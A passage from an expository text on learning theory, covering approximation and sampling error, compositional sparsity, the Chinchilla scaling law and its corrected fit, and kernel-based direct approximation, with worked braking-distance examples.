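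*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a code. A student model generates candidate training examples from a known random seed, and a teacher model trained on real data picks the ones the student learns from. The code records only these choices, which take few bits when teacher and student already agree. Its length does not depend directly on the number of parameters, but it comes to about one bit per parameter for language models trained with a compute-optimal amount of data. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models with billions of parameters, and they improve with scale.

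These results show that bounds for large networks need not be empty, but they do not answer Nagarajan and Kolter's specific objection, because they apply to a compressed model or a student rather than to the network that training originally produced. Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested that compression might work by removing the memorised noise. The token bounds of Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues also concern new continuations of texts in the training data, not entirely new texts.

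### A target made of small functions

The other proposal changes the approximation error by assuming structure in the target. A general target with d inputs and smoothness s takes about ε^(−d/s) parameters to approximate to within ε. Suppose braking distance depends on eight measurements that combine only in pairs. Tyre wear and tyre temperature determine the state of the tyres, road surface and water depth determine the state of the road, and these two results determine the grip. Load, brake temperature, speed and slope combine in the same way, and a final function of that result and the grip gives the distance.

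This target is a binary tree of seven functions with two inputs each. Mhaskar, Poggio and Liao showed in 2016 that a deep network with the same structure needs only about 7·ε^(−2/s) parameters. With s = 2 and constants set to 1, the counts are:

| Error | General function of eight variables | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 700 |
| 0.001 | 1 trillion | 7,000 |

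These counts don't include how errors build up through the tree. If each function passes on errors in its inputs without magnifying them, the total error over the three levels is at most 3ε. Keeping the total at 0.01 then takes about 2,100 parameters instead of 700. If each function can magnify errors tenfold, the total can reach 111ε, so the saving depends on the small functions not being too steep.

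The tree also reduces the number of examples needed. Jiao and colleagues explain that the rates for such targets depend on how smooth each small function is and how many inputs it has. With 100,000 examples and s = 2, going from eight inputs to two in the minimax rate lowers the error from about 0.02 to 0.0005, ignoring constants and logarithms. The classical balance still applies, with the number of inputs per function in place of d.

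### Whether deep learning needs this structure

In *Deep Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Poggio (2025) makes this property, called compositional sparsity, the central principle of machine learning. He starts from the general count, ε^(−d/s), which is the best possible for smooth targets under the usual conditions. By that count, networks of practical size could not approximate a typical function of hundreds of variables. Since they succeed on tasks with that many inputs, he concludes that the targets in those tasks must be special.

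Poggio draws on computer science to suggest what makes them special. A program runs in simple steps, each on a few values, so any function that a computer can calculate quickly is a composition of a manageable number of small functions. Poggio and Fraser concluded in 2024 that compositionally sparse deep networks can approximate every such function without an exponential number of parameters. Poggio expects sparsity to help explain generalisation and optimisation too, but calls its central role "a conjecture which may be wrong".

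Practical success does not show that compositional sparsity is the relevant property. Jiao and colleagues list other kinds of structure that can make problems with many inputs manageable, including a finite Barron norm, symmetry, and inputs that lie on a low-dimensional surface. A defender could reply that many such targets are also quick to compute and therefore compositional, but an assumption that covers everything a computer can calculate quickly does little to distinguish tasks that networks can learn from tasks they cannot.

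The engineer also has to find the composition. She observes only the braking distance, not the grip or the state of the tyres, and may not know which measurements belong together. Eight variables can form a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, so she could try them all. With 64 variables there are about 10⁷⁰ ways. Identifying one of these takes only about 233 bits, so not knowing the tree adds little to the estimation error, but searching for the right tree is difficult.

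Parity shows how hard that search can be for gradient descent. Suppose each input is a string of 60 random bits, and the label indicates whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The target is a tree of at most 59 functions, each combining two bits u and v into u + v − 2uv. About 70 noise-free examples are usually enough to identify the subset, and solving a system of linear equations finds it quickly.

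But the gradient contains almost no information about the correct subset. The 2⁶⁰ possible parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so no direction in weight space can correlate noticeably with more than a tiny share of them. For a typical subset, the useful part of the gradient is about a billionth of its normal scale, and measuring it would take around 10¹⁸ examples. Ordinary training therefore fails even though the approximation error can be zero and the sample requirement small.

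Braking distance should be easier to learn than parity because partial knowledge helps. A network that has learned only the effect of tyre wear predicts better than one that has learned nothing, so gradient descent can improve it step by step. In the parity problem, a network that has learned all but one of the relevant bits still predicts no better than guessing.

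## How model size is chosen in practice

An engineer with 100 braking records can choose a model size without any theorem by training models of several sizes and testing each on records held out of training. Developers of a large language model cannot do this at full scale, because one training run may use up the whole budget. Instead, they train many small models and extrapolate, often with a formula based on the split between approximation and sampling error. The formula resembles the classical balancing rule, but its trade-off comes from the cost of computing.

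### Testing sizes on held-out data

In the simplest test, the engineer sets aside 20 records as a validation set, fits constants, lines, quadratics and cubics to the other 80, and keeps the class with the lowest average loss on the 20. This loss estimates the total risk, so she does not need to know the target's smoothness or the size of the approximation or sampling error.

With only 20 validation records, she could pick the wrong model by chance. The true risks of the fitted line and the fitted quadratic differ by about 0.0056, but the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.0036, so the line will beat the quadratic roughly 6% of the time. In cross-validation, she instead divides all 100 records into five groups, holds out each group in turn, and averages the five validation losses. Every record then serves as a test case, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0016 and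 makes the wrong choice very unlikely. She still cannot reliably tell quadratics from cubics, but their risks differ by only 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one matters little.

Comparing the training loss with the validation loss also helps practitioners decide what to change. If both are high and close together, the model is underfitting, and the usual advice is to enlarge it or train it for longer. If the training loss is low and the validation loss is much higher, the model is overfitting, and the usual advice is to collect more data, strengthen the penalty on large weights or shrink the model. Underfitting corresponds roughly to approximation or optimisation error, and overfitting to estimation error, so practitioners use the vocabulary of the split every day without using any approximation theorem.

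The advice to shrink an overfitting model is unreliable. Yang and colleagues kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10 by widening their network, even though the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same dataset had overfitted, doing much worse on test images than on training images. An engineer has to train a smaller model to find out whether it would do better. Because of double descent, a search that stops at the first rise in validation error may miss a better model at a larger size.

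### Many small runs and one large one

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradient.

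Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used three methods to study how to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and training tokens D. In the second method, they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes at each, up to 16 billion parameters. Every model used the whole budget, so the larger ones read fewer tokens. At each budget, the final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, so they fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. With this method, the best N grew as C^0.49 and the best D as C^0.51.

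They then extrapolated from the small runs to the amount of compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The results implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They built this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

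Nothing in this method requires the split. It is the engineer's validation test at small sizes, followed by an extrapolation.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which normally shrinks as a run nears its end. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its runs and took the losses for shorter training from the middle of longer runs, where the steps were still large. Those losses were higher than a run planned to end at that point would have reached. Kaplan and colleagues therefore mistook optimisation error for an effect of having fewer tokens, and their advice encouraged developers to build models that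 were too large.

### A formula taken from the split

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The paper presents the formula as "following a classical risk decomposition". E is the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The other two terms come from using a transformer, the standard network for language. The second is there because "a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters underperforms the ideal generative process". The third is there because "the transformer is not trained to convergence", since it takes only a limited number of steps on a sample of the data.

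Their appendix derives this from the identity. Let f be the best possible predictor, g the best transformer with N parameters and p the one that training returns. Then

R(p) = R(f) + [R(g) − R(f)] + [R(p) − R(g)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, and the second combines the estimation and optimisation errors. Hoffmann and colleagues do not separate these two errors because a single pass through the data never reaches h, the empirical risk minimiser.

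Hoffmann et al. also expected from theory that the second term would fall like N^(−1/2) for networks with one hidden layer, and that the third would fall no faster than D^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient methods. Instead of using these exponents in the formula, they estimated all five constants from more than 400 runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With α = 0.34, halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, compared with 4 times at the theoretical rate.

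To find the best N for a given budget, substitute D = C/(6N), so that the quantity to minimise is A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At the best size, the two terms are therefore equal once each is multiplied by its own exponent. Solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)),

and D is whatever the budget then allows. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows, the ratio D/N changes with compute like C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes as budgets grow, which is why developers can use a single ratio as a rule of thumb.

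The second and third terms are about 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla, and 0.05 and 0.25 for Gopher. Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its shorter training raises it by 0.09, so the formula correctly predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

It also implies that Chinchilla was itself too large. Chinchilla's third term is twice its second, and the two are still far from equal after each is multiplied by its exponent. The best model for Gopher's compute budget has 40 billion parameters by this method and about 70 billion by the other two.

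### The mistake in the published fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this conflict to the way the formula had been fitted. They recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures, then fitted the formula again. The table compares the two fits, using 5.76 × 10²³ operations as Gopher's budget:

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
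|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Chinchilla: second and third terms | 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| Gopher: second and third terms | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.13 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 18 |

Rounding explains part of the difference. β was 0.2849 before rounding, and using 0.28 instead raises the third term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded exponents, the published fit gives the 40 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

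The other cause was that the optimiser searching for the five constants stopped before reaching the best fit, because it was minimising an average over the runs instead of a sum, which made the numbers too small. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues had become suspicious partly because the original error bars were far too narrow. They calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

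The corrected constants agree with the other two methods and with the size of Chinchilla. Other data give a similar ratio. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to 54 runs on C4, a collection of web pages, with α and β forced to be equal, and its constants imply 19.6 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the Chinchilla result held under sizeable perturbations in later checks.

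A mistake about the best size costs surprisingly little, though. With the corrected constants and Gopher's budget, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Second term | Third term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.131 | 0.046 | 1.994 |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 0.103 | 0.059 | 1.979 |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 0.063 | 0.099 | 1.979 |
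| 289 billion | 0.33 trillion | 0.050 | 0.127 | 1.994 |

A model half or twice the best size has a loss only 0.005 higher, which helps explain how a formula with badly wrong constants could go unchallenged for two years.

### Where the balance comes from

Under the classical rule, estimation error grows with model size, so a fixed sample would have a best model size even with unlimited computing power.

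The third term of the Chinchilla formula does not contain N, so for a fixed number of tokens, a larger model is always better. There is a best size only when computing is limited, because each extra parameter then uses operations that could have gone on more tokens. The formula keeps the identity and replaces the sizing rule with a new one, but it leaves out the trade-off on which the old rule depended. It is closer to the large-scale learning that Bottou and Bousquet described, where computing time runs out before the examples do.

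Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the third term does not depend on N. They reasoned that how fast stochastic gradient methods converge depends on the smoothness of the loss, not on the number of dimensions.

The two rules also differ in what their terms mean. In the classical rule, the approximation error is a property of the model class, and theorists bound it without training a model. In the Chinchilla formula, A/N^α is the part of the measured loss that varied with N and not with D. Nobody knows the risk of the best transformer with 70 billion parameters. If larger networks are harder to train, and the difficulty doesn't depend on the number of tokens, A/N^α includes the resulting optimisation error. E includes any part of the loss that is the same in every run.

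The fits therefore determine the total loss more precisely than its parts. Replacing the published constants with the corrected ones halves Chinchilla's third term and raises E by 0.13, more than the entire second term, yet it changes the predicted loss by less than 0.04 for both Chinchilla and Gopher. Treating E as the true entropy of text, or A/N^α as the true approximation error, would mean relying on the least certain numbers in the fit.

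Training on fresh text makes approximation and sampling error even harder to separate. Each batch is new, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the true risk. Training therefore reduces the true risk directly, though noisily, rather than fitting a fixed sample. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues could use the smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on new text. Adding a billion tokens adds both data and training steps, so experiments of this kind cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

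### Two accounts of the data term

Theorists have explained the third term in both ways. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, treats it as optimisation error. He separates the number of tokens in each batch, b, from the number of steps, T, where bT = D, and fits

L = E + A/N^α + B₁/b^β₁ + B₂/T^β₂.

Larger batches make each gradient less noisy, while more steps bring the weights closer to convergence. For a fixed D, the best batch size makes β₁·B₁/b^β₁ equal to β₂·B₂/T^β₂, the same kind of balance as between N and D. The last two terms then combine into one that falls as D^(−τ), with τ = β₁β₂/(β₁+β₂).

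The Chinchilla form is thus a special case that holds when developers choose the batch size well. If they keep b fixed and add tokens, only the number of steps grows. The batch term stays constant, and a fit without that term will include its value in E.

On one large set of runs, Schaipp found that the best batch size for D training tokens was about 0.667·D^0.566 tokens. For 100 billion training tokens, this gives about 1.1 million tokens per step and 89,000 steps. The formula also reduces the number of runs needed for tuning, because it can be fitted to runs with a poor batch size. Using only two batch sizes for each combination of model size N and D, or 28% of the runs, gave almost the same rule.

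His formula resembles a known bound for stochastic optimisation in which β₁ and β₂ are both 1/2, which would give τ = 1/4. The corrected Chinchilla exponent is 0.366, so real training improves faster than the bound guarantees.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, offer a sampling explanation instead. Suppose a text contains many useful features and a model learns each one from a single example. The remaining error then comes from features that have not yet appeared in the training data. If the r-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to r^(−ζ), and learning it lowers the loss by r^(−w), the error falls like D^(−(w−1)/ζ). With ζ = 1.4 and w = 1.5, for instance, the exponent is 0.36, very close to the corrected value.

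Both accounts can produce the observed curve, so the curve is not evidence for one over the other. Interpretations of the third term differ even among papers that use the same formula. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also cites the classical risk decomposition, but attributes the term to "finite dataset size", while Hoffmann and colleagues emphasised unfinished training.

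Zhao and Ren connect the second term to approximation theory. Under assumptions that include a smooth target and predicted probabilities that stay away from zero, their bound on the extra loss falls at the classical rate of N^(−2s/d), where s is the target's smoothness and d is the effective number of inputs. The measured α of 0.348 would fit s = 2 with 11 or 12 inputs, but it would fit s = 4 with 23 inputs equally well, and nobody has independently measured s or d for text. Approximation theory can suggest why the curve is a power law, but developers still have to estimate the exponent from training runs.

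### Whether the terms simply add up

The formula also assumes that more data helps small and large models equally. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law in which model size and data interact. Both laws fit a public collection of runs called Farseer very closely, with R² values of 0.995 for the Chinchilla form and 0.998 for the new law. The laws differed more on runs left out of the fit. The Chinchilla form's errors were about three times as large as the new law's for models larger than those in the fit, and about twice as large for longer training. At the furthest extrapolation the two did about equally well, but when the fit used a sparser selection of runs, the Chinchilla form's errors there were about six times as large.

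*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the original Chinchilla runs. The formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but when it is fitted only to those that used less compute, its predictions for the rest get worse as the gap in compute widens.

These failures matter more for predicting the loss than for choosing N. A developer who uses the formula to choose N needs only a rough estimate of the best value, because the loss changes little near it. A developer who uses it to decide whether a hundred-million-dollar run is worth the money also needs to know how low the loss will be, and the additive form is less reliable for predicting that.

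### When the text runs out

All of this assumes an ample supply of new text. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same scaling on web pages and computer code, and concluded that the results do not depend on the dataset "as long as one does not train for more than one epoch", meaning one pass through the data. Chinchilla's own training went slightly beyond this limit, with 1.24 passes through its main collection of web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

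If repeated tokens are counted as new, the formula implies, absurdly, that a finite sample can teach the model everything that unlimited text could. With 100 billion tokens and the corrected constants, the third term is 0.197 after one pass and 0.085 after ten, and it approaches zero with further passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the main study of repetition, found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of each further pass shrinks towards nothing.

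Repeating the data also brings back the classical situation, in which estimation error is a separate problem that more computing cannot fix. With more passes, the model starts to fit its particular sample, so the training loss is no longer a reliable estimate of the loss on new text. The developer then needs a validation set again, like the engineer with her 100 records.

Even so, she may not need to shrink the model. In the regression example with 100 records and a target that depended on 1,000 features, the error fell steadily as the model grew, provided that the engineer tuned the penalty at each size. This linear example doesn't prove that the same holds for transformers, but it shows that a large model can work with scarce data if regularisation is strong enough. A developer with little text and ample compute therefore has to tune N together with the penalty and the number of passes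 over the text, neither of which the Chinchilla formula helps her choose.

### Smaller models that cost less to run

Most developers do not aim for the lowest loss that a training budget can buy. They also pay to run the model, and running costs about 2N operations per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the number of training tokens per parameter for several models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
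|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 |

According to the survey, training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. Llama 3 8B was trained on far more tokens per parameter because its makers wanted a small model that would be cheap to use.

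The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of when training a smaller model on more data saves compute overall. The figures are only illustrative, because Llama's data and training differed from Chinchilla's and its ratio of tokens to parameters is far from Chinchilla's. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations and gives a predicted loss of 2.02. Reaching that loss with the least training compute takes 34 billion parameters, 640 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth as many. But the larger model needs about 5 × 10¹⁰ more operations for every token it processes in use. After about 11 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has the lower total compute, including training.

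In the small model, the approximation term is 0.17 and the data term is 0.03. The developer has deliberately accepted an approximation term more than five times as large as the data term because the small model's lower running costs will make up for it. She chose the size from a forecast of how many people will use the model, not by balancing the two errors.

### A new fit for every recipe

The constants in a scaling law are specific to a training recipe, the combination of architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Diffusion language models, for example, learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* refits the same formula for them and recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule at the same compute budget, with a model smaller by the same factor. This gives about 5 to 45 times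 as many tokens per parameter.

Changing the data can also have a large effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten benchmarks, because a loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar material. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Gopher used over 50,000 times as much compute as these models, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

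At a larger scale, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The company attributes the saving to tens of changes in the architecture, optimiser, objective and data. Magic estimates from fitted curves that the saving was 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

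Until recently, the largest developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

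Under a single scaling law, the curve should flatten rather than steepen if compute grows by the same factor every year. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so each reduction is smaller than the last. If the curve steepens, either compute has jumped or the recipe has changed.

OpenAI's chart does not show which of the two happened. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it would be more informative if it plotted loss against training compute instead of date. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that both happened. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had been out of reach. This fits the observation in Don't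 Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The same commentary cautions that the sample of code is small and that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Such a forecast also depends on the recipe, so if OpenAI did change its recipe, a forecast from runs with the old one would have missed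 the faster fall in loss in 2026.

A new training recipe can also shift the best model size substantially. Suppose better data halves B without changing the other constants. At Gopher's compute budget, the best model then grows from 72 billion parameters to 191 billion, and its training text shrinks from 1.3 trillion tokens to 0.5 trillion, so the ratio falls from 18 tokens per parameter to fewer than 3. But loss changes little around the best size. A developer who kept the old size would still lower her loss by 0.038 with the better data, and moving to the new best size would lower it by only about 0.007 more.

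## The proposal to build the approximation directly from the data

Mhaskar and colleagues want to replace the sizing rule. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, a modeller uses approximation theory to help choose a model class, optimises a model on the data, and only then studies its error on new inputs. They would instead use a formula to compute the approximation from the labels, and bound its error directly. With no empirical risk minimiser to find, there would be no optimisation error.

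Their case has four premises. The approximation rate used to choose a model's size may not apply to the network that training finds. Minimising the training loss may not lead to the target. An average error can hide large local errors. According to Mhaskar and Poggio, the split between approximation and sampling error is also unnecessary when the modeller knows the input distribution.

### Choosing the size before finding the weights

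The first premise is a sound criticism of the classical rule, as the two rates for ReLU networks showed. Mhaskar and O'Dowd add that the number of parameters may be the wrong measure of complexity. For networks that add up bumps around chosen centres, they say the smallest distance between centres is a better one.

But the objection does not apply to most current practice. Validation tests and scaling laws both use the losses of trained networks, which reflect the combined effect of network size and training method.

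Mhaskar and colleagues cite networks with dead layers and spectral bias as evidence for the second premise. Both cause optimisation error, which is a reason to add a third term to the split rather than abandon the other two. The premise is stronger for very large models, where many functions have zero training loss and some are far from the target.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the fault in the engineer's brakes adds 0.5 to the braking distance over a thousandth of the speed range. A model that misses the fault completely has an excess risk of only 0.00025, which is less than the sampling error of 0.0003 for a quadratic fitted to 100 records. The driver would still care much more about the fault.

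Mhaskar and colleagues illustrate this third premise with the function |cos x|^(1/4), which has two sharp cusps and is smooth elsewhere. They approximate it in two ways with waves of limited frequency. One keeps every wave up to the limit at full strength, and the other gradually fades out the faster ones. The table gives the share of points at which the error is at most 0.0001:

| Highest frequency | Sharp cut-off | Gradual fade |
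|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.56% | 56.25% |
| 256 | 3.52% | 79.30% |

The sharp cut-off has the lowest mean squared error of any combination of the same waves, so in the split it is g, the best function in the class. The faded version has a higher mean squared error but is much more accurate at most points, because it confines the error caused by the cusps to the area near them. This is a good argument against relying on average error alone. Neither approximation is a trained model, so this is not a comparison with machine learning.

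The maximum error would not have shown the difference either. Near a cusp, both errors shrink only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the highest frequency, so halving them takes 16 times as many waves. Mhaskar and O'Dowd give a similar example, comparing their method with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an old technique that averages nearby labels with positive weights. They tuned the two methods to have nearly the same root-mean-square error. Their method then had the larger maximum error but the smaller error at over 90% of the test points.

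These examples support checking errors point by point. An engineer can do that with any model, including a network trained on squared loss, if she has enough test records in each range of speeds. No way of measuring error will help her find the brake fault if none of her records falls in the band where it occurs.

### Whether maximum error breaks the decomposition

Mhaskar and Poggio preferred the maximum error because they were studying targets made of smaller functions, like the braking distance calculated from grip. In a network built the same way, the last function receives an estimated grip instead of the true one. The estimates may have a different distribution, so a small average error over true grips does not guarantee a small average error over estimated ones, while a bound on the maximum error applies to both.

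They write that the decomposition of the generalisation error into noise, approximation error and sampling error therefore "breaks down". This is true of the exact formula for squared loss. Its noise term separates only because the cross term averages to zero, which does not happen with a maximum.

The other two errors can still be told apart. Let U(p) be the largest distance between a predictor p and the target, and let g now be the function in the class with the smallest U. Then U(h) = U(g) + [U(h) − U(g)] for any h in the class, by the same adding and subtracting as before. The triangle inequality also gives a bound that is often easier to work with:

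largest |h − f| ≤ largest |h − g| + largest |g − f|.

The right side can overestimate the error, because the two differences may peak at different inputs or partly cancel. But it still has one term for the limits of the class and another for choosing the wrong member.

Mhaskar and Poggio's own theorems have a similar form. One concerns a combination of waves that fits every noisy label exactly. Its maximum error is at most a constant times the sum of ε, the largest error in any label, and the best maximum error achievable with waves of up to half the permitted frequency. The bound has no sampling term only because the construction also uses the target's true Fourier coefficients, which a modeller would not normally have. If the noise in the braking records is normal, ε also grows with the number of records, typically from about 0.27 for 100 records to about 0.45 for 100,000, so the guarantee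 gets worse as data accumulate. Mhaskar and Poggio have in mind labels with small errors, such as the output of a numerical simulation.

Another of their theorems does without the Fourier coefficients. If δ is the distance from x to the nearest training input and n is the highest frequency, the error at x is at most a constant times

(1 + nδ)·(ε + S/n),

where S measures the steepness of the target. The bound grows with distance from the data, so the cost of having a finite sample has returned in the factor 1 + nδ.

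### When the modeller knows the input distribution

The fourth premise is easiest to judge by trying it. The engineer knows that her test speeds are uniform between 0 and 1. She can therefore write down three polynomials that have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another over those speeds:

1, √12·(x − 1/2) and √5·(6x² − 6x + 1).

The coefficient of each polynomial in the best quadratic is the average product of the target and that polynomial. She can estimate it by multiplying each recorded distance by the polynomial's value at the corresponding speed and averaging over her records, without minimising anything or solving any equations.

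With 100 records, the resulting quadratic has an average excess risk of 0.0063, compared with 0.0003 for least squares. Label noise accounts for 0.0003 of the 0.0063. The other 0.0060 arises because 100 random speeds never cover the range perfectly evenly, which distorts the averages even when every label is exact. Least squares avoids this error because it recovers x² perfectly from exact labels.

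She can fix the direct method by weighting the records with a quadrature formula that is exact for polynomials up to degree four. Noise-free labels then reproduce x² exactly, so any remaining error comes from noise. Finding the weights requires solving linear equations, but the weights depend only on the speeds, so she could reuse them for any other quantity measured in the same tests.

Mhaskar and Poggio are right that knowing the distribution allows a direct construction, but the engineer still has to decide how many polynomials to keep. Her excess risk is exactly the approximation error, which is the sum of the squares of the coefficients she leaves out, plus the estimation error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients she keeps. Knowing the distribution therefore makes the split cleaner.

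### A weighted average of the labels

Usually the modeller does not know the distribution, or even the region in which the inputs lie. Mhaskar and O'Dowd assume that the inputs lie on an unknown smooth surface of dimension q inside a space with many more coordinates. For example, a signal measured at 100 moments may depend on only two underlying quantities, in which case q = 2. Their method has four steps:

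1. Place the inputs on a sphere, as in the ReLU construction. The angle between two inputs now measures how far apart they are.
2. Build a kernel, a function that determines how much weight a training example gets at each angle. For q = 1, up to a constant factor, it is Φ(θ) = 1 + 2·[h(1/n)·cos θ + h(2/n)·cos 2θ + … + h(1)·cos nθ]. The function h equals 1 up to 1/2 and then falls smoothly to 0 at 1, which is the gradual fade from the cusp example. For larger q, other polynomials replace the cosines.
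3. To predict at x, multiply each training label by the kernel's value at the angle between x and that training input, and average the results over all M examples.
4. This average estimates the target times the density of the inputs, so it is too high wherever examples are plentiful. Repeat step 3 with every label set to 1 to estimate the density, then divide by it.

The kernel is localised, with a peak about n^q high and about 1/n wide. Beyond the peak, it fades faster than any fixed power of the distance. With a sharp cut-off instead of h, the kernel for q = 1 would fade only in proportion to 1/distance, so a cusp would disturb predictions far from it.

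Some of the weights are deliberately negative. At a speed of 0.5, a symmetric average of nearby braking distances with positive weights is always above 0.25, because x² curves upwards. Negative weights can cancel this bias. But they can also make the estimated density in step 4 close to zero where examples are sparse, and dividing by it then magnifies any error.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers steps 1 to 3. Let f₀ be the density of the inputs on the surface and s the smoothness of the product f·f₀. If M is at least a constant times

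n^(q+2s)·log(n/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted average differs from f·f₀ by at most a constant times n^(−s) at every point of the surface. This guarantee covers the maximum error, holds for noisy labels and depends on q rather than on the number of coordinates. It also applies to the function that the engineer actually computes, which few guarantees for neural networks do.

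The assumptions are more restrictive than the simple formula suggests:

- The labels must lie within fixed limits, and s must be below 2. On an unknown curved surface, extra smoothness therefore does not improve the guaranteed rate. Positive kernels also stall at second order, so the proven advantage of negative weights is clearest when the surface is a flat slice through the centre of the sphere.
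- The surface must have no edge. The braking speeds run from 0 to 1 and their density drops abruptly to zero at the top speed, so the theorem does not apply to them without some adjustment.
- The modeller must know q. Mhaskar and O'Dowd suggest choosing it with a validation set. In their test with 100-coordinate signals and q = 2, setting q to 2 or 3 worked well, while lower or higher values gave larger errors.

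Solving for the error in terms of M gives M^(−s/(q+2s)), apart from a logarithm. The square of this is the classical minimax rate with q in place of d. With q = 10 and s = 1, an error of 0.1 requires n = 10 and about 10¹² examples, if we set constants to 1 and ignore the logarithm. The minimax rate limits every method, so dropping the split cannot reduce the number of examples needed.

### The balance inside the proof

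The proof compares the weighted average over M examples with what it would become if the sample were infinite. The triangle inequality then bounds the total error by two terms:

- The infinite-sample average differs from f·f₀ by about n^(−s), because waves and polynomials of degree n can follow only so much detail. This is an approximation error.
- The actual average differs from the infinite-sample one by about √(n^q/M). The kernel is about n^q high on a share n^(−q) of the surface, so its mean square is about n^q, and averaging M examples divides that by M. This is a sampling error.

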